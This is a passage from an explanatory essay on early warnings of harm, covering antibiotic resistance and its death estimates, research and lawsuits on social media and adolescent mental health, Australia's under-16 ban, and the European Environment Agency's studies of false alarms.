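In the same lecture, Fleming expected chemists to improve penicillin and mentioned streptomycin, a newly discovered antibiotic. Howard Florey, who shared the prize, described the "present great activity" in research on antibacterial substances in his own lecture that day, also called *Penicillin* (1945). For about two decades their optimism was justified. According to Bio Based Press, researchers found the mould that led to the cephalosporins in a Sardinian sewer in 1948. These drugs have a slightly different ring of atoms from penicillin's, which protects them from the enzyme that destroys penicillin. Edward Abraham, who had helped discover the enzyme, helped work out the cephalosporins' structure.

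Each new antibiotic cured patients whose infections resisted the older ones. This made the number of cures a poor measure of resistance, because cures depend on whether any drug still works. Suppose a new antibiotic arrives every five years and each works for fifteen. Doctors then always have about three that work. If discovery stops, patients keep recovering for another fifteen years while the number of working drugs falls from three to none. A forecaster would learn more from the number of working drugs than from the number of cures.

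Discovery slowed, partly because it became harder. Researchers had found most early antibiotics by screening moulds and soil bacteria, and these searches increasingly turned up substances they already knew. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, notes that most drugs now in late development derive from established classes. Bacteria that resist an older drug may already partly resist new drugs from the same class. In the model, a drug loses half its effectiveness after 10 cycles if one bacterium in 1,000 resists it at the start, compared with 27 cycles if one in 100 million does.

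Another reason is that a valuable new antibiotic may sell very little, because patients take it for only a week or two and doctors sensibly hold the newest drugs in reserve. The American company Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its antibiotic plazomicin.

### Deaths attributable to resistance and deaths associated with it

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project publishes two counts of deaths, one about four times the other. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are those that would not have happened if the drugs had worked against the same infections. Deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would not have happened if the same people had had no infection at all.

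Suppose 100 people have resistant infections and 30 of them die, but 20 of those 30 would have died even if the drugs had worked. All 30 deaths are associated with resistance, and 10 are attributable to it. The attributable count better reflects the harm to patients when a drug fails. The associated count is more useful for estimating how many deaths a vaccine or clean water might avert by preventing the infections.

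| Year | Deaths attributable to resistance | Deaths associated with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
| 2019 | 1.20 million | 4.94 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

The small change between 1990 and 2019 is the net result of several larger ones. The project calculates that population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year, while lower death rates from sepsis, the organ failure that severe infection can cause, reduced the number by 3.1 million. Growing resistance among the bacteria involved added 675,000, and a shift towards more dangerous species added another 227,000. Better prevention and care, including vaccines and sanitation, kept the total almost level while the drugs became less reliable.

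Deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance fell by about 60 per cent among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by about 90 per cent among people aged 70 and over.

The project forecasts 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050. Most of the increase in deaths comes from a larger and older population. The age-adjusted death rate falls slightly in the forecast, from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. A widely quoted 2016 review estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, about five times the project's forecast of attributable deaths for that year.

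These estimates rest on 520 million records, but the data on how often different causes of death involve sepsis come from only 23 countries. The researchers also assume that resistance multiplies a patient's risk of dying by the same amount everywhere and at every age. Because the forecast extends past trends, it could be too low if resistance to a last-resort drug rises steeply, as in the doubling example, or too high if a good new class of drug appears. The researchers estimate that a steady supply of new drugs against one troublesome group, the Gram-negative bacteria, would prevent 11 million deaths by 2050. Better hospital care and access to existing antibiotics would prevent 92 million, though that figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance.

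The World Health Organization's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* counts resistant infections rather than deaths, drawing on 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that one in six confirmed infections was resistant in 2023, and one in three in South-East Asia and the eastern Mediterranean. More than 55 per cent of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, resisted the drugs that doctors normally try first against it in bloodstream infections.

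The one-in-six figure may overstate resistance among infections in general, because doctors often send a sample to a laboratory only after a first treatment has failed. Nearly half of countries supplied no data for 2023, and according to PAHO, the countries with the greatest difficulties were the least able to measure them. After eighty years of warnings, resistance is still unlikely to be detected in many of the places where it is probably worst.

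### Why the remedy differs from the one for lead

Regulators could remove lead from petrol because there were other ways to prevent engine knock, and any reduction in airborne lead benefited children. If doctors had stopped using penicillin in 1945 for fear of resistance, their patients would have immediately lost all the benefits that later patients might lose to resistance.

Most of the late harm from antibiotics is lost benefit of this kind. Mrs X, in Fleming's story, dies of a pneumonia that might well have killed her before penicillin existed. But the loss is larger than a return to the 1930s, because medicine now depends on these drugs. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) says that surgery, childbirth and cancer care become riskier as antibiotics fail. Resistant strains may also cause some infections that would not otherwise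 have occurred, which would be a harm beyond the lost benefit.

Fleming asked people to use penicillin differently, and Swann's committee asked farmers to give up particular uses. Patients can lose very little from such changes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 courses go to people with colds and other viral infections. Doctors could stop prescribing those 30 without depriving anyone of a cure. If that reduced the share of sensitive bacteria killed per cycle from 50 to 35 per cent, resistant bacteria would become the majority in the forty-third cycle instead of the twenty-seventh.

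### What the warnings changed

Britain restricted penicillin to prescription in 1947, which addressed self-medication but left doctors free to prescribe as much as they liked. The effect of the Swann report is easier to trace because it named particular uses and governments acted on it. According to the European Environment Agency, Britain, and later the European Community, adopted most of the recommendations in the 1970s and then weakened them. In 1975 the Community allowed tylosin as a growth promoter, although the report had recommended prescription-only use. Britain never set up the studies that would have tracked resistance.

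Opponents of restrictions had scientific arguments as well as commercial ones. In 1977 a Swedish working group concluded that the risk from antibiotics in feed was negligible because they mainly affected a group of bacteria that did not pass on resistance. In 1988 J. R. Walton argued that the doses in feed were too low to select for resistant bacteria, almost the reverse of Fleming's claim that low doses were the danger. Research in the 1990s contradicted both arguments.

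Sweden nevertheless banned growth promoters from January 1986, after its farmers asked for a ban because they feared losing their customers' confidence. Total antibiotic use in Swedish animals fell from about 50 tonnes in 1985 to about 20 in 1996. A Swedish commission later listed 17 causal steps that researchers would have to study to measure the risk to people properly. It estimated that this would take at least five to ten years and would have to be repeated for every resistance gene and every drug. Under Kehoe's rule, which kept leaded petrol on sale until somebody proved harm, farmers could have kept using growth promoters while that research was done.

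Denmark had better evidence when it banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995. Avoparcin is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals reserved for infections that resisted other drugs. Danish scientists had shown that bacteria resistant to one drug also resisted the other, that avoparcin made such bacteria more common in animals, and that the bacteria could reach people through food. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997, four more growth promoters in 1999 and the rest in 2006. The United States ended the use of medically important antibiotics to promote growth in animals in 2017, nearly half a century after the Swann report.

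The Danish ban on avoparcin reduced resistance in animals. In 1995 about three-quarters of samples of one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens were resistant to avoparcin, and by 2000 fewer than one in ten were. In pigs, resistance hardly fell until farmers also stopped using tylosin in 1998, because the genes for resistance to the two drugs were passed on together. Both results fit the mechanism, including the disadvantage to bacteria of carrying resistance when the drug is absent, which the simple model leaves out.

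It is harder to show that farm restrictions reduced human infections. The European Environment Agency accepted that the use of antibiotics in human medicine matters more than their use on farms, and resistance in hospitals could rise even as it fell on farms. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) reports some progress towards the European Union's targets for using fewer antibiotics, but little towards most of its targets for resistance.

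Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that resistant *Klebsiella* infections in Europe rose by an estimated 72 per cent between 2019 and 2025, when the target was a 5 per cent fall. Bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since 2021, when they were high during the pandemic. Worldwide, 173 countries told WHO in 2026 that they had a resistance plan, but only 22 per cent of countries said theirs was both funded and fully in effect.

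## Harm from changes in the product, its users and its scale: social media

Social media products have changed while keeping their names, whereas penicillin stayed the same while the bacteria changed. A student who joined Facebook in 2005 could look up the profiles of people at the same college. Someone who opens Facebook today gets an endless stream of posts and videos chosen by software, many of them from strangers. A study of the early service is evidence about the current one only if the differences between them don't affect the harm in question.

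Researchers still disagree about whether any version of social media has damaged adolescents' mental health, but they agree much more on how much the product has changed.

### What changed under the same name

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, and for two and a half years it admitted mainly people with an email address from a participating college. In September 2006 it opened to anyone aged 13 or over and introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' updates on one page. The Like button followed in 2009. Facebook, and later Instagram, the photo-sharing service it bought in 2012, stopped ordering posts only by time and used software to pick the ones each user was most likely to respond to. Designers adopted endless scroll, which removes an obvious place to stop by loading more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. TikTok then built a huge audience with short videos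 from users its viewers had never met.

Smartphones changed where and when people used these services. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 37 per cent of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2012, and by 2018 about 95 per cent had one or could use one. A teenager who had once visited a site on the family computer could now use it at school and in bed.

| | Facebook at US colleges, 2005–2006 | Large platforms in the 2020s |
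|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly students | More than half the world's population, including many children under 13 |
| Device | Computer | Phone |
| What users see | Profiles of people they look up | A ranked stream, much of it from strangers |
| Typical time per day | 10 to 30 minutes at one university | About two and a half hours across all platforms |

In a 2025 ruling in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, federal judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Meta itself had emphasised this to show that it competed with TikTok and YouTube.

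Suppose harm comes mainly to people who spend more than three hours a day on a service, and one user in a hundred did so in 2007. A survey of 286 students would have included about three of them. Even if all three were unwell, the researchers would not have noticed, so q, the chance of detecting the harm, would have been close to zero. If a third of users later spend more than three hours a day on the service, the 2007 survey is no reason to think they are safe.

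Changes in the product and its users also weaken old evidence of harm. Users may learn to ignore what once upset them, and companies can remove bad features as well as add them. Anyone who dismisses a reassuring study from 2007 because the product has changed should be equally careful with a study from that period that found harm.

### The early record

Some of the best-known early research was favourable. In *The Benefits of Facebook "Friends"* (2007), Ellison, Steinfield and Lampe surveyed 286 undergraduates at Michigan State University, nearly all of whom used Facebook. Those who used it more intensively reported more social capital, meaning the help and information people get from knowing others. The link was strongest for loose acquaintances, and stronger among students with low self-esteem or low satisfaction with life. The survey could not show whether Facebook increased students'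 social capital or sociable students used Facebook more, but the result was plausible and nobody has overturned it.

People had larger hopes for social media's effect on politics. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, ran a Facebook page that helped bring Egyptians out to protest in January 2011. He told CNN soon afterwards that to liberate a society, you only had to give it the internet. In a 2015 talk, he said he had been wrong, because the same tools had later helped divide Egyptians.

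He had been partly right. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, cite research that used the uneven spread of Facebook worldwide, and of the network VK in Russia, to show that social media increased participation in protests. Other researchers used the spread of VK and Twitter in the same way and found that hate crimes increased. Social media helps scattered people find one another and act together, whatever their aims, and in 2011 observers had mostly seen supporters of democracy use it.

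### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The strongest evidence that early Facebook did harm comes from the period of the Michigan State survey. Because Facebook reached colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, Braghieri and colleagues could compare them. They pieced together the arrival dates at 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them to more than 430,000 answers to a national survey of student health. They then estimated

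*effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change at colleges whose access stayed the same*

The subtraction removes fixed differences between colleges, which matter because the first colleges to get Facebook were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. It also removes anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The remaining difference is the effect of Facebook, if mental health in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The researchers tested this by checking whether trends diverged before Facebook arrived, and by comparing students at the same college who had access for different lengths of time.

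An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this with a rise from 25 to 27 per cent in the share of students with depression, and with about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The effect grew the longer students had been on the platform, at least over the two and a half years the researchers could follow.

They think the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with other students. The effect was larger among students likely to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what students were posting at the time.

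The health survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate describes whole colleges. This weakness is limited, since by September 2005 there were 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates at the first hundred colleges. The average response rate was only 37 per cent, and the answers were self-reported. A post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), points out that the version of Facebook studied had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence about later features. They calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under strong assumptions.

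If the finding that Facebook increased depression among college students is right, the early evidence was misleading even about the early product. Ellison and colleagues studied friendships, and a student can gain acquaintances but feel worse after seeing posts about their parties. Even a college that surveyed 500 students before Facebook arrived and another 500 afterwards would have missed a two-percentage-point rise in depression about nine times in ten. The finding was published sixteen years after the events, when Facebook no longer existed in that form.

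### Paying people to leave

A randomized experiment does not require assuming that colleges would have followed parallel trends. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. Everyone in the main sample had been willing to deactivate for $102 or less, so the result may not apply to people who value Facebook more.

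Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran two larger trials with a total of about 35,000 people before the 2020 election. One group deactivated for six weeks and the other for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who deactivated Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 for those who deactivated Instagram for six weeks. The Facebook gain came mostly from people over 35, and the Instagram gain from women under 25.

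The second of these patterns matches the fear that Instagram harms young women most. But the researchers called the breakdown by age and sex exploratory, and comparing many subgroups will usually turn up some large differences by chance. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, also stressed that the researchers themselves reported that the overall Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The trials studied adults during a bitter election, so they provide little evidence about thirteen-year-olds during an ordinary school term.

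In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical of the alarm about social media, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, and that people who give up a habit may feel worse at first. They also said that the longer experiments mostly showed a benefit.

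The estimated effect was 0.085 in the colleges and 0.09 in the first deactivation trial. People who disagree about social media are often interpreting nearly the same estimate. They disagree about whether the effect is real, whether it applies to children, and whether an effect of that size matters when nearly everyone is exposed.

### The case made by Haidt and Twenge, and the replies

Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that between about 2010 and 2015 a childhood of unsupervised play gave way to one spent on phones. He thinks that as a result children slept less, had more trouble paying attention and spent less time with friends in person, and that some became addicted. He argues that girls were harmed more because they spent more time on visual platforms that encourage users to compare themselves with others.

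The psychologist Jean Twenge had drawn attention to the timing earlier. Twenge, Joiner and colleagues (2018), in *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates*, analysed surveys of about half a million American adolescents. Depressive symptoms rose after 2010, especially among girls, and adolescents who spent more time on screens reported more symptoms. According to official figures cited by Braghieri and colleagues, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2018.

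Two trends can rise together without being connected, and critics asked how strong the link was among individual teenagers. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski used three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and what they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the whole range of analyses instead of choosing one. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses was more negatively associated with well-being than technology use was.

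Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that "technology use" included television and computers, and that the analysis mixed boys with girls. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. If one teenager in ten is depressed overall, a correlation of 0.06 means that about 11 per cent of heavy users (one standard deviation above average use) are depressed, compared with 9 per cent of light users (one standard deviation below). At a correlation of 0.2, the figures are about 13 and 7 per cent. Much of the disagreement over "small" correlations is therefore about which teenagers and which kinds of technology use to include.

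Neither correlation shows what causes what. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *The great rewiring* (*Nature*, 2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She argued that studies following young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used social media more, or differently. She worried that blaming phones would distract from other causes of distress.

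Another kind of study supports her. *The Role of Likes* (2023) describes a study that surveyed adolescents every year for eight years. Those who spent more time on social media than others were more likely to be anxious or depressed. But when an individual adolescent's use rose or fell, their mental health did not change with it. We would expect this result if unhappy teenagers are drawn to social media. Another possible explanation is that hours are a poor measure of exposure, because an hour of messages from friends may have quite different effects from an hour of videos about dieting.

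Official reviews have not settled whether social media harms young people. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. In the same year, the US Surgeon General concluded that there was not enough evidence to call it safe for children. These conclusions are compatible because both found the evidence too weak, the first to establish harm and the second to establish safety. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, still describe the evidence as largely correlational, with links that are often weak and depend on the child, the content and the way the child uses social media.

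### Why an average can mislead in both directions

An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone felt very slightly better. It could also mean that one person in ten gained 0.6, a large gain, while the rest did not change, or that a fifth gained 0.7 while everyone else lost 0.1 because they missed their friends. A doctor or a parliament might respond quite differently to each of these cases, although the average is the same.

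Some errors make social media look worse than it is. Unhappy teenagers may seek it out, which would produce a correlation between use and unhappiness even if use did no harm. People in a deactivation experiment know which group they are in, and those who expect a break to help may report that it did.

Other errors hide harm, such as comparing users with non-users when both are affected. If a class moves its social life onto phones, a student without an account also spends evenings alone, so the comparison shows little difference. Kehoe's studies of leaded petrol had the same weakness because his control subjects also carried lead. The college comparison partly avoids this problem because it includes everyone on campus, but it covers only the service as it was twenty years ago.

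Averages across countries and years don't resolve the dispute either, because many things besides phones changed after 2010, including how readily young people report distress and how often American doctors screen for it. Some harm to some adolescents is quite likely. A large average effect is possible but unproven, and social media could have caused almost none of the rise in depression or a substantial share of it.

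### What the companies knew, and what the juries decided

Meta had better data than outside researchers, and some of its findings have become public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. It also said that body image was the exception among the twelve problems in the survey, and that on the other eleven, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse.

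A court filing released in November 2025 described another internal project, from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta ended the work because it disliked the results. The company said the method was flawed.

Girls' answers about whether an app makes them feel worse are weak evidence of cause. The test of a week without Facebook has the same problem as the published trials, because participants' expectations could affect how they report feeling. Still, the research gave Meta specific reasons to investigate further. Meta kept the findings private, which made others less likely to detect a harm if there was one.

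In March 2026 two American juries decided against Meta. In Los Angeles, jurors awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a young woman who said the design of their services had addicted her and damaged her mental health. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta argued that her troubles had other causes, including her family life, and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube was a streaming platform, not social media. In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state, which accused it of misleading the public about safety and failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Meta said it disagreed with both verdicts and would appeal.

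A verdict does not measure the average effect of social media on teenagers. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether it was more likely than not that negligent design had played a substantial part in harming one person. She could have been harmed even if the average teenager was not, and lawyers do not pick the plaintiffs for early trials at random. The New Mexico case was mainly about deception and predators, so it provides almost no evidence about whether scrolling causes depression. But exposure to predators is also a harm, and Facebook largely avoided it in 2005 by admitting only college students.

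### The collective trap

The popularity of a social network is even weaker evidence of its value than the popularity of most products, because people may join only to avoid being left out. Suppose a student's social life is worth 100 points if nobody at her college uses a certain app, 90 if everyone does, and 60 if everyone but her does. Once the others have joined, she gains 30 points by joining too, so she would pay to use the app even though she would be 10 points better off if it did not exist.

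In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Using real money, they asked how much students would need to be paid to give up their accounts for several weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would value having others at their university deactivate as well. By the first measure, the usual one in economics, both platforms benefited their users. When the researchers included the harm each platform does to people who stay off it, the total became negative.

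The University of Chicago's summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students without accounts would pay $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Users valued TikTok 33 per cent more, and Instagram 24 per cent more, when their peers were on it. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an account of the 2024 draft, the platforms made 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users worse off. Those shares have changed between drafts, so they are best treated as about half.

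The participants were college students, who may differ from both children and older adults. Some might pay to get classmates off TikTok because they disapprove of it, even if this wouldn't make them any happier. It is also hard to know how one would feel if an app that everyone uses disappeared. Even so, the result undermines the inference that people benefit from a product if they keep using it. Motorists' continued purchases of leaded petrol were evidence that it benefited them, but a student's daily use of Instagram is evidence only that she prefers using it to being the only person who doesn't.

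The trap also makes the deactivation experiments harder to interpret. In the example, researchers who paid only this student to leave the app would find that she lost 30 points, and might conclude that the app was good for her. They would have to remove the app from the whole college to find the other 10 points.

### Australia's attempt at correction

Australia has tried something close to that nationwide. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The law took effect almost 22 years after Facebook opened. By then, using such services had become an ordinary part of childhood, which is the situation Collingridge's dilemma describes.

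Barnes and colleagues questioned 436 adolescents before the law took effect and reached 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, most of them through their own accounts and some through a false account or somebody else's. Only 2 or 3 per cent had needed software to disguise their location.

To estimate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. Daily use differed by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −92 to +83, too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. The comparison included only 49 teenagers below the cutoff and 38 above it, and the study had been designed around a drop of 45 points. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, so the law may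 have had a modest effect that the comparison was too small to confirm. If the trap is real, the comparison has another problem, because a sixteen-year-old whose younger friends have left has less reason to stay.

The regulator's survey is larger. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in three months, but the share using the platforms with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. The companies had not tried very hard to check ages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, reports that testers opened 50 accounts while giving their age as 16, and nine of the ten platforms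 never asked for proof.

Most children told eSafety that their well-being had changed little or not at all, but this is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them. If leaving improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a fall of 4.4 percentage points in use would raise the average by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of about a thousand families to detect.

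Some of the survey results suggested that the social pressure to use social media might be easing. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 per cent, and children reported using messaging services and online games more often.

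In *Lessons from Australia's social media ban for kids*, Pazzanese describes an economics working paper that found nearly three-quarters of Australians aged 14 and 15 were still on social media, mostly because their friends were. If each teenager would leave once half their friends had gone, a law that removed one in ten might change very little, while one that removed six in ten might lead the rest to leave too. Weak enforcement could therefore make a law look useless when a stronger version would work.

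The minister Andrew Leigh has defended the government's approach by pointing out that drinking-age laws don't achieve full compliance either (*Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, 2026). Ministers have proposed doubling the maximum fine, and by October they were preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). Lawmakers are considering a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on online services, with risk assessments and protections for children.

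*Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that Reddit and a rights group told the High Court in November that the ban infringes freedom of political communication. The mother of one teenage campaigner said she feared what social media could do to young people, but thought a ban would leave them unprepared for it.

Other countries are acting before the results are in. Britain announced similar restrictions in June 2026, and the lower house of the French parliament has voted to bar children under 15 from social media. Barnes and colleagues plan to question their sample again this December, and eSafety's last survey is due at the end of 2027. By then, every child who was 14 when the law began will be old enough to hold an account.

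## Which signals warned early, and how often alarms were false

Evidence pointed towards harm from leaded petrol, CFCs and antibiotics years before people generally accepted it. The table sorts that evidence by type and adds the disputed case of social media. The last column shows how long before general acceptance the evidence appeared, based on the dates given earlier (the 1970s for lead and 1985 to 1987 for CFCs).

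| Signal | Where it appeared | Who could have seen it | How long before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known toxicity of an ingredient | Lead in petrol | Any doctor or chemist, before the first sale in 1923 | About 50 years |
| Persistence with no known way of being removed | CFCs in the air as far as the Antarctic | Readers of Lovelock's 1973 paper | 12 to 14 years |
| Harm in the most exposed group | Deaths at Bayway in 1924; lead stored by garage workers in 1926 | Newspaper readers; the Surgeon General's committee | About 50 years |
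| Adaptation shown in the laboratory | The enzyme that destroys penicillin, 1940 | Bacteriologists | 8 years before most staphylococci at one London hospital were resistant; 29 before the Swann report on animal feed |
| Private data at odds with public claims | Meta's research on its users, 2019 and 2020 | Only Meta's staff, until leaks and lawsuits | Harm still disputed |

None of these signals alone established harm. Lovelock, for example, knew that CFCs stayed in the air but saw no hazard in them.

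A signal became much more useful when somebody combined it with a second fact. Molina and Rowland, for example, combined the persistence of CFCs with the published chemistry of ozone. For lead, the missing second fact was how much people breathed in on the streets, which the 1926 committee could only guess.

Private data are the hardest to use because outsiders usually see them late and leakers choose the documents that look worst. Private documents can also contain evidence about a product's benefits, as Midgley's memo about alcohol fuel did.

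### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency collected many histories of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For the first, the agency chose 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease, whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. It asked each chapter's author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what the consequences were and what others could learn. Most of the authors had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs.

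For the second volume, the European Environment Agency took advice on topics from its scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The new topics included leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT.

All 14 cases in the first volume were "false negatives", hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless. The editors also wanted false positives, where a precaution had proved unnecessary, and asked industry representatives for examples. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25, but would not submit even the strongest half-dozen for the volume.

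The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the gap between a warning and effective action was often years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when past exposure to asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year.

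The length of the gap between the first warning and government action depends on which warning counts as the first. Researchers looking back can search the archives for the earliest person to voice a fear that proved right, but someone reading factory inspectors' reports in 1898 could not tell which fears those would be. The gap also combines the time scientists needed to gather evidence with the time governments spent ignoring it.

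The lessons on monitoring are more useful to a forecaster, because monitoring affects q, the chance that a real harm would already have shown up. Between 1898 and the 1920s, several people recommended studies of deaths among asbestos workers, and the methods existed, but nobody monitored the workers systematically. British officials cited a lack of evidence about mad cow disease when nobody had looked for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but research on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989. It eventually showed that they did.

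The editors recommend measuring conditions early, so that people can recognise a change. They also want anyone who calls for more research to state what question it will answer, how long it will take, who will pay, and whether precautions should wait for the result. They admit that research can increase uncertainty. When Canadian scientists added more biological data to a model of fish stocks, the interactions between species became harder to predict.

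People noticed the acute effects of sulphur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos and two other hazards before they discovered the chronic ones, sometimes decades before. CFCs and mad cow disease had no such early effects. Acute harm is therefore a reason to look for chronic harm, but its absence is only weak evidence of safety.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A collection of disasters can't show how often warnings are wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, examines alleged false alarms instead. It builds on a 2007 study by Hansen and colleagues, who looked for cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and reports.

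They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first to international expert panels, then national ones, then journal articles. If the experts disagreed, the case usually didn't qualify.

| Category | Cases | Example |
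|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly by critics | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the slow approval of food irradiation, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. Of the four, only saccharin and irradiation involved fears about a technology.

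The number of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined, so Hansen and Tickner's count does not establish their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. If a false alarm is any warning of a harm that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible, a warning can count whether or not regulators acted on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by this definition, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of it.

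Excluding the narrow definitions and the trade-offs, 4 of the remaining 32 settled cases were false alarms, or about 13 per cent. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the figure would be 15 of 43, or 35 per cent. If the 32 undecided cases proved harmless too, it would be 63 per cent. This range doesn't describe warnings in general, because the list contains only cases that a critic had singled out. It omits sound warnings that nobody disputes and scares that people soon forgot.

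Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said, for example, that the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and doubtful statistical associations as known causes. At least one entry supports his objection, because the list includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although food regulators generally consider it safe.

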